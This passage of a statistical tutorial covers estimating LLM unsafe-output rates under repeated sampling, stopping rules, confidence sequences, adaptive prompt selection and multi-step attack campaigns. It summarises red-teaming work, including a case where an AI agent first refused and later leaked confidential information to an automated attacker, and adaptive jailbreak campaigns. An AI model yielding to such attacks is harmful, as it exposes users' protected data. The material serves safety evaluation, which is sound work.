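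The tester who draws ten outputs, and ten more only if the first ten are all safe, gets an odd unbiased estimate. If the first batch contains a failure, the estimate is the usual one from ten outputs. If the first batch is clean, every possible order begins with ten safe outputs, so the estimate of θ_k is 0 for any k up to 10, even if every output in the second batch is a failure. The second batch affects the estimate only for k above 10. For example, one failure in it gives an estimate of 0.5 for k = 15.

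The tester also cannot find a better unbiased estimate of p from the same final counts. Bibbona and Rubba extend a 1947 theorem on when the path-counting estimate is the only bounded unbiased estimate. For two outcomes, it is the only one if the plan is closed and, at each n, the values of c at which sampling continues form an unbroken range. The ten-then-ten rule meets both conditions.

*Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) analyzes a plan that here would stop at three unsafe outputs or five safe ones, whichever came first. If a test ends with two unsafe outputs and five safe ones, the last must be safe, so the two unsafe ones are among the first six. They can occur in 15 orders, 5 of which begin with an unsafe output, so the estimate is 5/15, or 1/3, while the observed rate is 2/7. If the test ends with three of each, the estimate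 is 4/10, while the observed rate is 1/2. (The paper's table gives 3/5 for this case because of a miscount.) In both cases, the estimate equals the unsafe rate among all outputs except the last, whose label was fixed by the stopping rule.

As with a fixed budget, the unbiased estimate sometimes has a larger mean squared error than the biased one. Bibbona and Rubba simulated 10,000 random walks on a grid, each stopped when it reached ten steps above its start. When the chance of an upward step was 0.4, the observed share of upward steps averaged 0.436, while the corrected estimate averaged 0.400 and had a smaller mean squared error. When the chance was 0.7, the observed share was still too high on average, but its mean squared error was slightly smaller than that of the corrected estimate.

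### Stopping at the first or r-th failure

When sampling stops at the first unsafe output, the only possible order is N − 1 safe outputs followed by an unsafe one. The first k outputs are all safe exactly when N > k, so the unbiased estimate is 0 if N > k and 1 otherwise, which is the all-or-nothing rule again. When k = 10, the estimate is 0 whether the run took 11 attempts or 1,000, and its standard deviation is 0.29 if p = 0.01.

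If the tester stops after M attempts with no unsafe output, the estimate is 0, and the rule stays unbiased as long as M is at least k. If M is less than k, no unbiased estimate exists, for the same reason that none exists when a fixed number of samples is too small.

Waiting for more failures gives a less erratic estimate. Let N now be the number of attempts needed to see r unsafe outputs. The last one is unsafe by construction, and the other r − 1 can be anywhere among the first N − 1 positions, which allows C(N − 1, r − 1) orders. In the orders that begin with k safe outputs, those r − 1 must all lie after position k and before position N. There are C(N − 1 − k, r − 1) such orders, so

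θ̂_k = 1 − C(N − 1 − k, r − 1) / C(N − 1, r − 1) when N > k, and 1 otherwise.

The corrected estimate equals the ordinary subset estimate for N − 1 attempts with r − 1 failures, so a tester can delete the final failure and reuse existing code. For example, if the fifth failure occurs at attempt 500, the uncorrected formula gives 0.096 for k = 10 and the corrected one gives 0.078.

At k = 1 the formula reduces to (r − 1)/(N − 1). Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, gave this estimate for sampling until a set number of events occur, now called inverse sampling. Lengyel, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, explains why this method is useful for rare events. With a fixed number of samples, the relative error grows as failures become rarer. With inverse sampling, the standard deviation is about p/√(r − 2), a constant fraction of p. Waiting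 for 102 failures gives a relative error of about 10% whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million.

A test that runs until it finds r failures needs an unpredictable number of outputs. The average is r/p, so finding 102 failures at p = 0.00001 would take about ten million outputs, and the test would never end for a prompt with p = 0. To prevent this, the tester can stop at r failures or M attempts, whichever comes first. If there were r failures, the tester deletes the last one before applying the ordinary formula. If there were fewer, the tester applies the formula to all M outputs. Path counting shows that this combination is unbiased for every k up to M.

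Lengyel also compares shortcuts for k = 2. Using the raw rate r/N as p in 1 − (1 − p)² overstates the true value by about 2p/(r − 1), which is about 25% of that value when r = 5 and failures are rare. Using Haldane's rate understates it by about p²/(r − 2), which is tiny for small p. So Haldane's correction to the rate already removes most of the bias when k × p is small.

Without a cap, inverse sampling can also give unbiased estimates of quantities for which no fixed number of samples can. Tarafdar and colleagues give the example of 1/p, here the average number of attempts until the first failure, for which N/r is an unbiased estimate.

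### First-failure logs from many prompts

Automated tests often record only the attempt at which each prompt first failed. This gives a crude estimate for one prompt, but logs from hundreds of prompts can be very informative. They have the same form as the data in survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Lengyel notes that reliability engineers use the same distribution for the lifetime of a component. Here, a prompt's lifetime is the number of attempts up to its first failure, and the average θ_k is the share of prompts whose lifetime is k or less.

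If every clean prompt receives at least k attempts, the tester can count the prompts that failed by attempt k. Stopping after a prompt's first failure gives the same count as making exactly k attempts at every prompt, because later outputs cannot change a prompt's score from 1. In the earlier benchmark, where half the prompts have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2, stopping early reduces the average number of attempts per prompt from 10 to 7.2 at k = 10. However, a tester who also wants to estimate θ_1 can then use only the first output of each prompt.

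Such logs can be misleading. In the benchmark, the average p is 10%, but dividing all failures by all attempts gives about 6.2%, because the risky prompts leave the test early and the safe ones account for most of the attempts. For the same reason, the failure rate among the remaining prompts falls from 10% at the first attempt to 2.4% at the tenth, even though the model has not changed.

Sometimes clean prompts stop at different points, perhaps because the budget ran out. Statisticians call these lifetimes *censored*: the tester knows only that each is longer than the number of attempts made. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, from 1958. For each attempt number j, let a_j be the number of prompts still under test and d_j the number that fail for the first time at that attempt. Then

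θ̂_k = 1 − ∏ (1 − d_j/a_j), for j from 1 to k.

Suppose we try each of 100 prompts five times, and 20 prompts produce an unsafe output. We then stop testing a random half of the other 80, and 4 of the remaining 40 produce an unsafe output in the next five attempts. The estimated chance of no unsafe output in ten attempts is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the estimate of the averaged θ_10 is 0.28. Counting the 40 prompts we stopped testing as safe would give 24/100 = 0.24, and leaving them out would give 24/60 = 0.40.

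If the prompts are a random sample and censoring is unrelated to their risk, each factor has the correct expected value given the earlier results. The product is then unbiased, as long as censoring never leaves the test without prompts. It is easy to make censoring depend on risk by accident. If a tester stops sampling the prompts with the firmest refusals, the safest prompts drop out and the estimated risk for later attempts will be too high.

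### Intervals for a tester who keeps looking

If testers did not write down their stopping rule, it is harder to correct for, because no one can count the orders of results it allows. Ordinary confidence intervals do not solve this, since their guarantee covers only a single look at a planned sample size. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect of repeated looks in simulated rankings of six equally good models. With 200 looks at the data and a nominal error rate of 5%, two standard methods wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. With one planned look, they did so in less than 4%.

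A *confidence sequence* replaces the single interval with a series of intervals C_1, C_2 and so on, such that

Pr(p lies in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the results after each output and stop for any reason, and the current interval still has the stated guarantee. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^k to both ends of each interval, as with a fixed-budget interval, gives a confidence sequence for θ_k whose guarantee covers every n and every k at once. However, the point estimate c/N is still biased if the decision to stop depended on the data, even when the estimate lies inside a valid interval.

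The simplest construction divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, assigns 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n, so the shares add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, turns each share into a margin of error. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the share is about 3 in 100 million and the margin is ±0.095.

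*Stitched* bounds waste less by dividing the error among blocks of sample sizes, each twice as long as the one before. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies one to repeated outputs for a single prompt, with the margin

√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the interval extends 0.055 on either side of the estimate. The method samples until the whole interval is above or below a permitted failure rate. If the budget runs out first, it returns "undecided".

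The idea is sound, but the printed margin is too narrow to hold for every n. It allows an error probability of δ at n = 1, δ/2 at n = 2, δ/3 at n = 4, and so on, and the sum of these allowances is infinite. If p is one half, the observed rate is certain to fall outside the margin eventually. The reported experiments also do not match the formula. With a permitted rate of 40% and δ = 0.05, the formula cannot lead to approval before the 17th output or rejection before the 7th, but the paper reports averages of 9.3 outputs for easy questions, all approved, and 6.1 for hard ones, all rejected.

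### Sharper bounds for rare failures

Even ±0.055 is far too wide for most safety work. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, the interval for p runs from 0 to 6.5%, and the interval for θ_10 runs from 0 to 49%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 the standard deviation of a single score is only a fifth as large, but the interval from Hoeffding's inequality is just as wide.

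A better choice for 0-or-1 scores goes back to Herbert Robbins, and *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) sets it out. To test a candidate value of p, compare two probabilities of the observed count c. One is the binomial probability if p is correct. The other is the average of the binomial probabilities over all failure rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally, and it is 1/(n + 1) for every c. If p is correct, the second probability divided by the first behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. Ville's inequality limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1/δ to at most δ. The interval therefore keeps every p for which

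(n + 1) × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c) > δ.

| Method (n = 1,000, c = 10, 95%) | Interval for p | Interval for θ_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one planned look | 0.5% to 1.8% | 4.7% to 16.9% |
| Robbins, equal weights | 0.2% to 2.8% | 2.1% to 24.7% |
| Mohandas's margin, as printed | 0 to 6.5% | 0 to 49% |
| *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | 0 to 10.5% | 0 to 67% |

Robbins' interval is about twice as wide as the fixed-budget one, which seems reasonable given that it lets the tester stop at any time. Its advantage over Hoeffding's inequality is greatest when there are no failures. To show that p is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 safe outputs with a fixed budget, 12,400 with Robbins' sequence and 3.4 million with Mohandas's margin.

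The weights can be unequal, as long as the tester chooses them before seeing the data. In simulations, *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* found the intervals more conservative when the weights favoured values far from the true one. Safety testers usually expect p to be near 0, which is a reason to put more weight there. Jeffreys' weights, a standard choice that favours values near 0 and 1, reduce the number of safe outputs needed from 12,400 to about 8,100.

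*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes the matching stopping rule. The tester picks a small rate ε, stops when the whole interval lies below ε, and declares p "practically zero". If p is above ε, the chance of ever making that declaration is at most δ.

For graded harm scores, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) extends the same kind of bound to any values within fixed limits, without assuming a particular distribution. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) gives another bound that adapts to the variance and was tighter than several earlier variance-based bounds in its own tests on 0-or-1 data with p = 0.1. Both papers bound the mean score of a single attempt, but the mean does not determine the expected worst score in k attempts.

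### Sequences for U-statistics and for benchmarks

Several papers from 2026 build confidence sequences directly around U-statistics, which would cover the worst-score estimator. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Inference for U-statistics* (Cai, Hu and Li, 2026) treats averages over pairs, so its method applies to the expected worst score in two attempts. The width shrinks roughly as √(log log n / n), only slightly more slowly than that of a fixed-sample interval. But the guarantee is asymptotic, which means it becomes accurate as more samples are collected before monitoring begins. The main guarantee in *Martingalized U-statistics-based sequential inference* (2026) is also asymptotic. That paper also proves that sequences with an exact guarantee exist, but their constants may depend on the unknown distribution, so a tester might not be able to compute them.

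*Boot-AVT* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows groups of any fixed size, but only for *degenerate* U-statistics, in which learning one observation does not change the expected result for a group. The subset estimator is not degenerate when p is between 0 and 1, because learning that one output is unsafe determines the result for every group that contains it. These methods are unnecessary for yes-or-no labels, since a confidence sequence for p already gives an exact guarantee for every θ_k. An asymptotic method would also be a poor choice for rare failures, where a thousand outputs may contain only one or two unsafe ones.

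On a benchmark, p differs between prompts. If a tester draws a fresh prompt for each attempt, Robbins' sequence covers the average failure rate p̄, and converting it gives an interval for the pooled value. The interval's upper end is also a valid upper bound on the averaged value, which is never larger than the pooled value, but its lower end may be too high. To cover the averaged value, the tester can give each randomly drawn prompt up to k attempts, stopping at the first failure, and apply the sequence to the yes-or-no scores, one per prompt.

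Suppose an evaluator wants a guarantee for each of J equally weighted groups, such as prompt families, and combines the groups' intervals into an overall one. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates that, in a simple symmetric case, this overall interval is at least √J times as wide as one built from the pooled data. With ten families, it would be more than three times as wide, and reaching a decision would take on the order of ten times as many samples. An evaluator who needs only the overall figure should therefore pool the data.

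Sequential methods can still greatly reduce the number of answers an evaluation needs. *Rank Confidence Sequences* identified the top three of 395 models on the knowledge test MMLU with 6.2% of the answers that a full evaluation would need. Most models were far from the top-three boundary, so their testing could stop early. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses older models' records to shorten the evaluation of a new one, and uses the results so far to help choose the next question.

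*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the method that comes closest to handling repeated attempts at one prompt. The method samples responses until it can certify that one answer's probability exceeds a threshold, and it limits the chance of ever certifying wrongly. The same test can certify that a prompt's p is above a tolerated level if "unsafe" is treated as the answer. Each new response is weighted according to what came before, and a separate scoring model may influence the weights. A bad scoring model may delay the certificate but cannot invalidate it.

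### The likelihood argument

Many statisticians would object that the stopping rule should not matter once the data are in. The probability of ending with c unsafe outputs in n attempts is K × p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), where only K depends on the rule. K does not involve p, so it cancels when we compare how well two values of p explain the data. Suppose one tester plans 100 attempts and sees one unsafe output, on the last attempt, while another stops at the first unsafe output, which also comes on attempt 100. According to the *likelihood principle*, both testers have the same evidence about p. Bayesian estimates follow this principle. With a prior that treats every p as equally likely, both testers get an expected p of 2/102, or about 2%.

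The first tester's unbiased estimate of θ_10 is 0.1, and the second's is 0. A defender of the likelihood principle would find this absurd, because identical outputs from the same model lead to different conclusions depending on what the tester would have done in other circumstances. The criticism has some force, and an estimate of 0 after a failure is hard to defend as a summary of what the tester knows about that prompt.

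A Bayesian estimate that ignores the stopping rule can still be biased, because bias depends on all the results the procedure could have produced, and the stopping rule determines which results those are. If p is 1%, the estimate from a uniform prior averages 2.0% over repeated tests of 100 outputs and 6.4% over repeated runs that stop at the first failure.

Unbiasedness concerns an estimator's average over the data that a fixed p_i could produce. The Bayesian calculation instead starts from the observed data and averages over the possible values of p_i. If a very large set of prompts has p_i spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prompts that fail once in 100 attempts, on the last attempt, have an average p_i of 2/102 under either rule. The Bayesian answer is therefore right for that group, but in general its accuracy depends on how well the prior matches the actual spread of p_i.

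Bayesian intervals carry a further risk when the tester chooses when to stop. If the tester recomputes a 95% Bayesian interval after every output and continues for long enough, the interval is certain to exclude the true p at some point, and the tester could stop there. Robbins' sequence guards against this by using a stricter standard for ruling out a value. Under the uniform prior, it compares δ with the Bayesian's updated probability density at p. The 95% sequence keeps every value whose density is still more than a twentieth of what it was before the test.

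A published result should therefore state the stopping rule as well as n and c. Readers who prefer Bayesian methods can ignore the rule, but anyone who wants an unbiased estimate needs it to work out K.

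## What happens when earlier results steer the testing?

Under a stopping rule, the tester uses earlier results to decide when to stop sampling. The tester can also use them to choose which prompt to sample next, which prompt to report, and what to include in the next attempt. Each of these last three choices can make the subset estimator's estimates misleading, even when the total number of outputs is fixed in advance.

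### Choosing which prompt to sample next

Giving every prompt the same number of samples can waste outputs on prompts whose risk is already clear. Kazdan and colleagues propose a simple alternative. Before each output, the tester finds the prompts with the fewest unsafe outputs so far and picks the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random. At first, the tester samples all the prompts in turn. Once a prompt produces an unsafe output, it is not sampled again until every other prompt has produced one. This method suits estimates for large k, because prompts that often produce unsafe outputs need few samples there.

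But the subset estimate for each prompt is now biased. Suppose every prompt in a large benchmark has p = 0.01, and the tester follows the rule until each prompt without a failure has had 100 outputs. The other prompts got no more outputs after their first failure, so the average is about 63 outputs per prompt. For k = 10, the true chance of at least one unsafe output is 0.096, but the subset estimates average 0.253. The bias has the same cause as in a test that stops at the first failure, although here the tester never decided to stop testing any particular prompt.

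The direction of the bias depends on which prompts get the extra samples. Write N for the number of outputs a prompt receives. By Wald's identity, the expected value of c is p times the expected value of N. Since c is also c/N multiplied by N, the definition of covariance gives

E[c/N] − p = −Cov(c/N, N) / E[N].

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves this for any rule that uses past results to choose among several sources of data. Under Kazdan and colleagues' rule, prompts with high early failure rates get fewer samples, so the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too high on average. If a tester samples more wherever failures appear, the observed rates will be too low on average. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this second result for a broad class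 of rules and gives clinical trials that favour promising treatments as an example.

Shin and colleagues add that stopping early on high results, or picking the source with the highest result, pushes the bias upwards. A test that combines these practices with extra sampling of risky prompts can therefore be biased in either direction. These results concern c/N, the subset estimate at k = 1. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the observed rate still converges to the true rate as the sample grows. However, few safety tests sample each prompt enough to rely on that.

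### Why a fitted curve can survive the steering

Kazdan and colleagues assume that the p_i follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and can take many shapes between 0 and 1. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, rather than using the per-prompt estimates.

The tester's choices of prompt depend only on results already in the record, so, like a stopping rule, they cancel when the tester compares how well two candidate curves explain the data. Each prompt contributes the factor

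Be(α + c_i, β + n_i − c_i) / Be(α, β),

where Be is the beta function and prompt i had c_i unsafe outputs among n_i. The factor would be the same if the tester had fixed every n_i in advance.

The fit also stabilizes as the budget grows. If every p_i lies strictly between 0 and 1, every prompt eventually fails again, the lowest count keeps rising, and the tester keeps returning to every prompt. Each observed rate then approaches p_i, and the fitted curve approaches the one the tester would get from the true p_i. The researchers point out that the resulting estimate of the averaged θ_k may still be wrong, because the true p_i may not follow a beta distribution.

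This convergence argument fails if a prompt has p = 0. Its failure count stays at 0, so once every other prompt has failed once, the rule uses the rest of the budget on prompts that cannot fail. This may be less of a problem in practice. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the prompts had p = 0.3 and half had p = 0, and their rule still reduced the error faster than equal sampling did. At k = 1,000, the main uncertainty was whether the prompts with p = 0 could fail at all, and the rule used its samples on those prompts.

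The other, stricter condition is that every attempt must be a fresh draw with the same p_i, however many attempts came before it. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude methods that use earlier results to improve later attempts, including adaptive jailbreaking.

Bayesian estimates need no correction for how the prompts were chosen, for the same reason that the likelihood needs none. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, update a distribution for each p_i after every output, then sample the prompt expected to be most informative about how many of the p_i exceed a chosen threshold. One version of the method needed 43–44% fewer outputs than equal sampling on two benchmarks for AI agents, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. It gave little advantage on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, because GPT-4o-mini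 behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

Kazdan and colleagues' simulations gave a similar result. Their rule helped most when a few prompts rarely failed and the rest failed often. It helped very little when most prompts rarely failed, because it then spread the samples almost evenly. The second case is typical of safety benchmarks for well-defended models, so steering is unlikely to save many samples there.

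A tester who still wants an unbiased estimate for each prompt can sample a fixed batch of at least k outputs from every prompt before any steering begins, and compute the subset estimate from that batch alone. A confidence sequence for each prompt provides intervals that remain valid under any such steering.

Broadwater suggests a different kind of steering, in which the tester keeps sampling a prompt only until its estimated failure rate stabilizes, typically after 20 to 50 outputs. This is risky for rare failures, because the estimate stays at 0 until the first failure appears and so looks stable. If p = 0.01 for each prompt, 82% of prompts have no failures after 20 outputs, but the 95% upper bound on p for those prompts is still 14%.

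### A shallow first pass and a deep second one

Steering can also aim to find as many risky prompts as possible instead of estimating how risky they are. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a two-stage version of this on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They sampled five outputs per prompt from each of two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, then tried to predict which of the prompts that had produced no failures would fail in a deeper test.

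The predictions came from a classifier trained on the five-output results. Its inputs were a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and simple features of the prompt's text. The researchers scored each prompt with a classifier trained only on prompts with different intents. To check the ranking, they tested 150 separate outputs for every prompt, none of which the classifier used. A *hidden failure* was a prompt with no unsafe outputs among the first five but at least one among the 150.

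| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs unsafe, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of outputs unsafe, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 outputs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 outputs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 outputs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 201 of 493 (40.8%) | 40 of 561 (7.1%) |

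The first pass measured the average failure rate well but missed about half of Qwen's risky prompts and more than two-thirds of Gemma's. The ranking made the search for these missed prompts more efficient. For Qwen, testing the top-ranked tenth would find a quarter of them, two and a half times as many as testing a random tenth. This would take about 74,000 outputs, compared with 738,000 for a full test. For Gemma, testing the top-ranked tenth would find 19%, nearly twice as many as a random tenth.

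A much simpler method did almost as well. It ranked prompts by how closely their meaning matched the five most similar prompts that had already failed. It found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Gemma. Failures seem to cluster by topic, and a tester can use this without training a classifier. A smaller check on 313 StrongREJECT prompts had similar results but included very few failures. Without a safety prompt, for example, the top-ranked tenth contained 3 of 21 hidden failures.

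Some of these discoveries may be errors by the automated judge. A human rater agreed with the judge on 80% of 200 outputs, and disagreed with about a fifth of its "unsafe" labels. One output wrongly labeled "unsafe" among 150 is enough to make a prompt count as a hidden failure, so the classifier may partly have learned which prompts produce outputs that the judge tends to mislabel.

Broadwater and Broadwater warn that failure rates among the selected prompts don't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. Hidden failures made up 40.8% of Qwen's top-ranked tenth but only 16.0% of all its initially clean prompts. A low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe, since three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked below the top tenth.

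The separate run of 150 outputs avoids another bias. The researchers selected prompts because their first five outputs were safe. Including those five with the later outputs would have made the estimated failure rate for each selected prompt too low on average.

### Reporting the worst prompt

A tester can introduce bias by picking the prompt with the highest estimate, even when every prompt gets the same number of samples. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, all with p = 0.01, and the tester samples 50 outputs for each. Every prompt has a true θ_10 of 0.096, but the highest count of unsafe outputs varies by chance.

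| Most unsafe outputs for any prompt | Probability | Subset estimate of θ_10 for that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 24.9% | 0.363 or lower |
| 3 | 60.4% | 0.496 |
| 4 | 13.3% | 0.603 |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 0.689 or higher |

In about three out of four evaluations, at least one prompt has three or more failures, so the tester reports a risk of at least 0.496. The average reported risk is 0.48, five times the true risk. Each of the 100 estimates is unbiased if the tester picks the prompt in advance, but the highest estimate usually belongs to a prompt that, by chance, failed more often than its true failure rate predicts.

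Ordinary confidence intervals do not reveal the problem. With three failures among 50 outputs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for p starts at about 1.25%, above the true value of 1%. The interval for the worst prompt therefore excludes the true value in three out of four evaluations. To cover all 100 prompts at once, the tester could use a 99.95% interval for each. For three failures, the interval for θ_10 would then run from about 2% to 95%, which is valid but too wide to be very useful.

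Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on leaderboards, where the top-scoring model has often had some luck. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

In safety testing, the same effect can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 outputs each and releases the version with the fewest failures. If all ten have a true failure rate of 2% and their results are independent, the released version will have a measured failure rate of 1.1% on average.

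The simplest remedy is to draw new samples for the chosen prompt and discard the ones that led to its selection. In the example, 50 new outputs give an estimate of θ_10 that averages 0.096, the true value. The new estimate is unbiased for the chosen prompt, but that prompt may not be the riskiest, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the highest true θ_k in the benchmark. The original maximum estimate is, on average, never below that highest true value. If the two estimates are far apart, the benchmark needs more samples.

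If fresh samples are unavailable, the tester can split the existing ones, using 25 outputs per prompt to choose the worst prompt and the other 25 to estimate its risk. The estimate is unbiased for k up to 25, but both steps are noisier. Xu and colleagues tested a correction that uses all the data. It repeatedly resamples a smaller set of tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's new score exceeds its original one. When they ranked the models on half the tasks and checked the scores on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The correction's theory assumes many tasks for a fixed number of models. A safety test with 100 prompts and an average of half a failure per prompt is far from meeting that assumption, so fresh samples are the better choice.

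Kher and colleagues instead calculate a Bayesian distribution for the worst prompt's failure probability. This accounts for the selection if the prior is right, but with many prompts the prior can largely determine the result. Suppose the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and 100 prompts each give 50 safe outputs. Even with no failures, the median estimate for the worst prompt's failure probability is about 9%.

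### Weighting chosen prompts

A tester may want to test risky prompts more deeply and still estimate the average for the whole benchmark. This is possible if every prompt has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Write π_i for the chance that prompt i enters the deep test, and estimate its θ_k from fresh outputs. The estimate for the benchmark is

(1/m) × Σ θ̂_k,i / π_i, summed over the selected prompts.

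A prompt with a one-in-nine chance of selection counts nine times when selected, to represent the similar prompts left out. If its selection probability is π_i, its expected contribution is π_i × θ_k,i / π_i = θ_k,i, so the estimated total is unbiased. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces this weighting to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work on surveys.

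For example, suppose a first pass flags 10 of 100 prompts. The tester then examines all ten in depth, along with ten chosen at random from the other 90. If the fresh estimates average 0.40 for the flagged prompts and 0.02 for the randomly chosen ones, the weighted estimate for all 100 is (10 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.02)/100 = 0.058. The plain average of the 20 prompts examined in depth is 0.21, about 3.6 times as high.

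The tester must leave some of the selection to chance. If only the top-ranked tenth of prompts can enter the deep test, the other prompts have π_i = 0, and no weighting can correct for their absence. Adding a small random sample of low-ranked prompts solves this and lets the tester estimate how many failures the ranking misses.

The weights become more complicated if the tester chooses prompts one at a time and updates the probabilities after each result. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimator that adjusts for this dependence on earlier results. On text-classification tasks, using a second, sometimes much smaller, model to guide the choice of examples typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random choice. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies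 similar weights to comparisons between models. Choosing comparisons to identify the best model raised the rate at which the method could certify a winner from 38% to 52%.

### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

So far, each attempt has been a fresh draw, and earlier results have affected only which prompt the tester samples or reports. Many attackers, human or automated, also change what they send based on the last reply. The failure probability then changes from one attempt to the next, and no weighting of prompts can correct for that.

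Consider a tester who always fails five times while learning about the model and then always succeeds. A log of ten attempts contains five unsafe outputs. For k = 3, the subset estimate is

1 − C(5, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 10/120 = 0.917,

but the true chance that this tester succeeds within three attempts is 0. The formula treats a group such as attempts 2, 7 and 9 as a possible set of three attempts, although nobody could make attempt 7 without first making the six before it. A longer log makes the estimate worse, because it adds more successes from the later stage.

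The solution is to treat each whole *campaign*, from the first attempt to the last, as one observation. The tester runs R independent campaigns from the same starting point and records the step at which each first succeeds. The estimate of θ_k is the share of campaigns that succeed within k steps. Each campaign has probability θ_k of doing so, so the estimate is unbiased however the attacker learns, and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies with n = R. For the tester in the example, the estimate equals the true θ_k, which is 0 for k up to 5 and 1 from k = 6 onwards.

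Suppose 4 of 20 campaigns succeed within 30 steps. The estimate of θ_30 is 20%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 44%. The subset estimator is useful again when applied to whole campaigns, because independent campaigns are exchangeable even though the attempts within each one are not. For five attackers working separately, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds within 30 steps is 1 − C(16, 5)/C(20, 5), or 0.72.

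The choice of unit also affects what counts as success. *GreyZone* (2026) reports two case studies in which an automated testing service attacked applications built on AI agents. In one, an agent rejected the first request, but the service later obtained confidential information. In the other, the service used feedback from the application to refine its request but never obtained the protected credential. The paper recommends evaluating complete episodes against explicit success criteria, since an attack can succeed after a first refusal or fail despite a cooperative reply. Two cases are too few to show how often either pattern occurs.

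### What independent campaigns require

Campaigns are independent only if nothing carries over between them. Kaur defines a replication as running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. This condition is easy to violate, because an automated attacker may save successful strategies and reuse them, and a human tester remembers what worked yesterday. If such learning is part of the threat, the whole series of campaigns counts as one replication, and the tester needs several separate series.

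Some dependence is less obvious, such as when a tester saves a campaign halfway through and runs ten different continuations from that point. This takes less work than ten full campaigns, but the continuations share the same first half, so they tend to succeed or fail together, as prompts from one family do. An interval that treats them as ten independent campaigns will be too narrow.

The main drawback of campaigns is that they need many outputs for each observation. Twenty campaigns of 100 steps use up to 2,000 outputs but provide only 20 observations. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on θ_100 is 14%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 failed campaigns, or about 30,000 outputs. Ending each campaign at its first success saves outputs without causing bias, but abandoning campaigns that seem unlikely to succeed does cause bias, because the tester cannot know whether they would have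 succeeded later.

Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert as a single trial if each probe is based on the reply to the last. If all the probes fail, that one failed campaign only rules out success rates above 95% for campaigns of that length, at 95% confidence. Treating the probes as a hundred independent attempts would wrongly give a 95% upper bound of 3% on p. Kaur calls this miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

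### What a failed campaign is worth as evidence

Although campaigns are expensive, each can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's illustration, campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts in a fixed benchmark and safe ones on 0.05%. Under these assumptions, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. Kaur therefore recommends improving how well a test separates safe models from unsafe ones, which can be more efficient than adding prompts.

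These success rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. To estimate how often campaigns succeed against unsafe models, the tester needs a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because the tester needs a model known to be acceptably safe.

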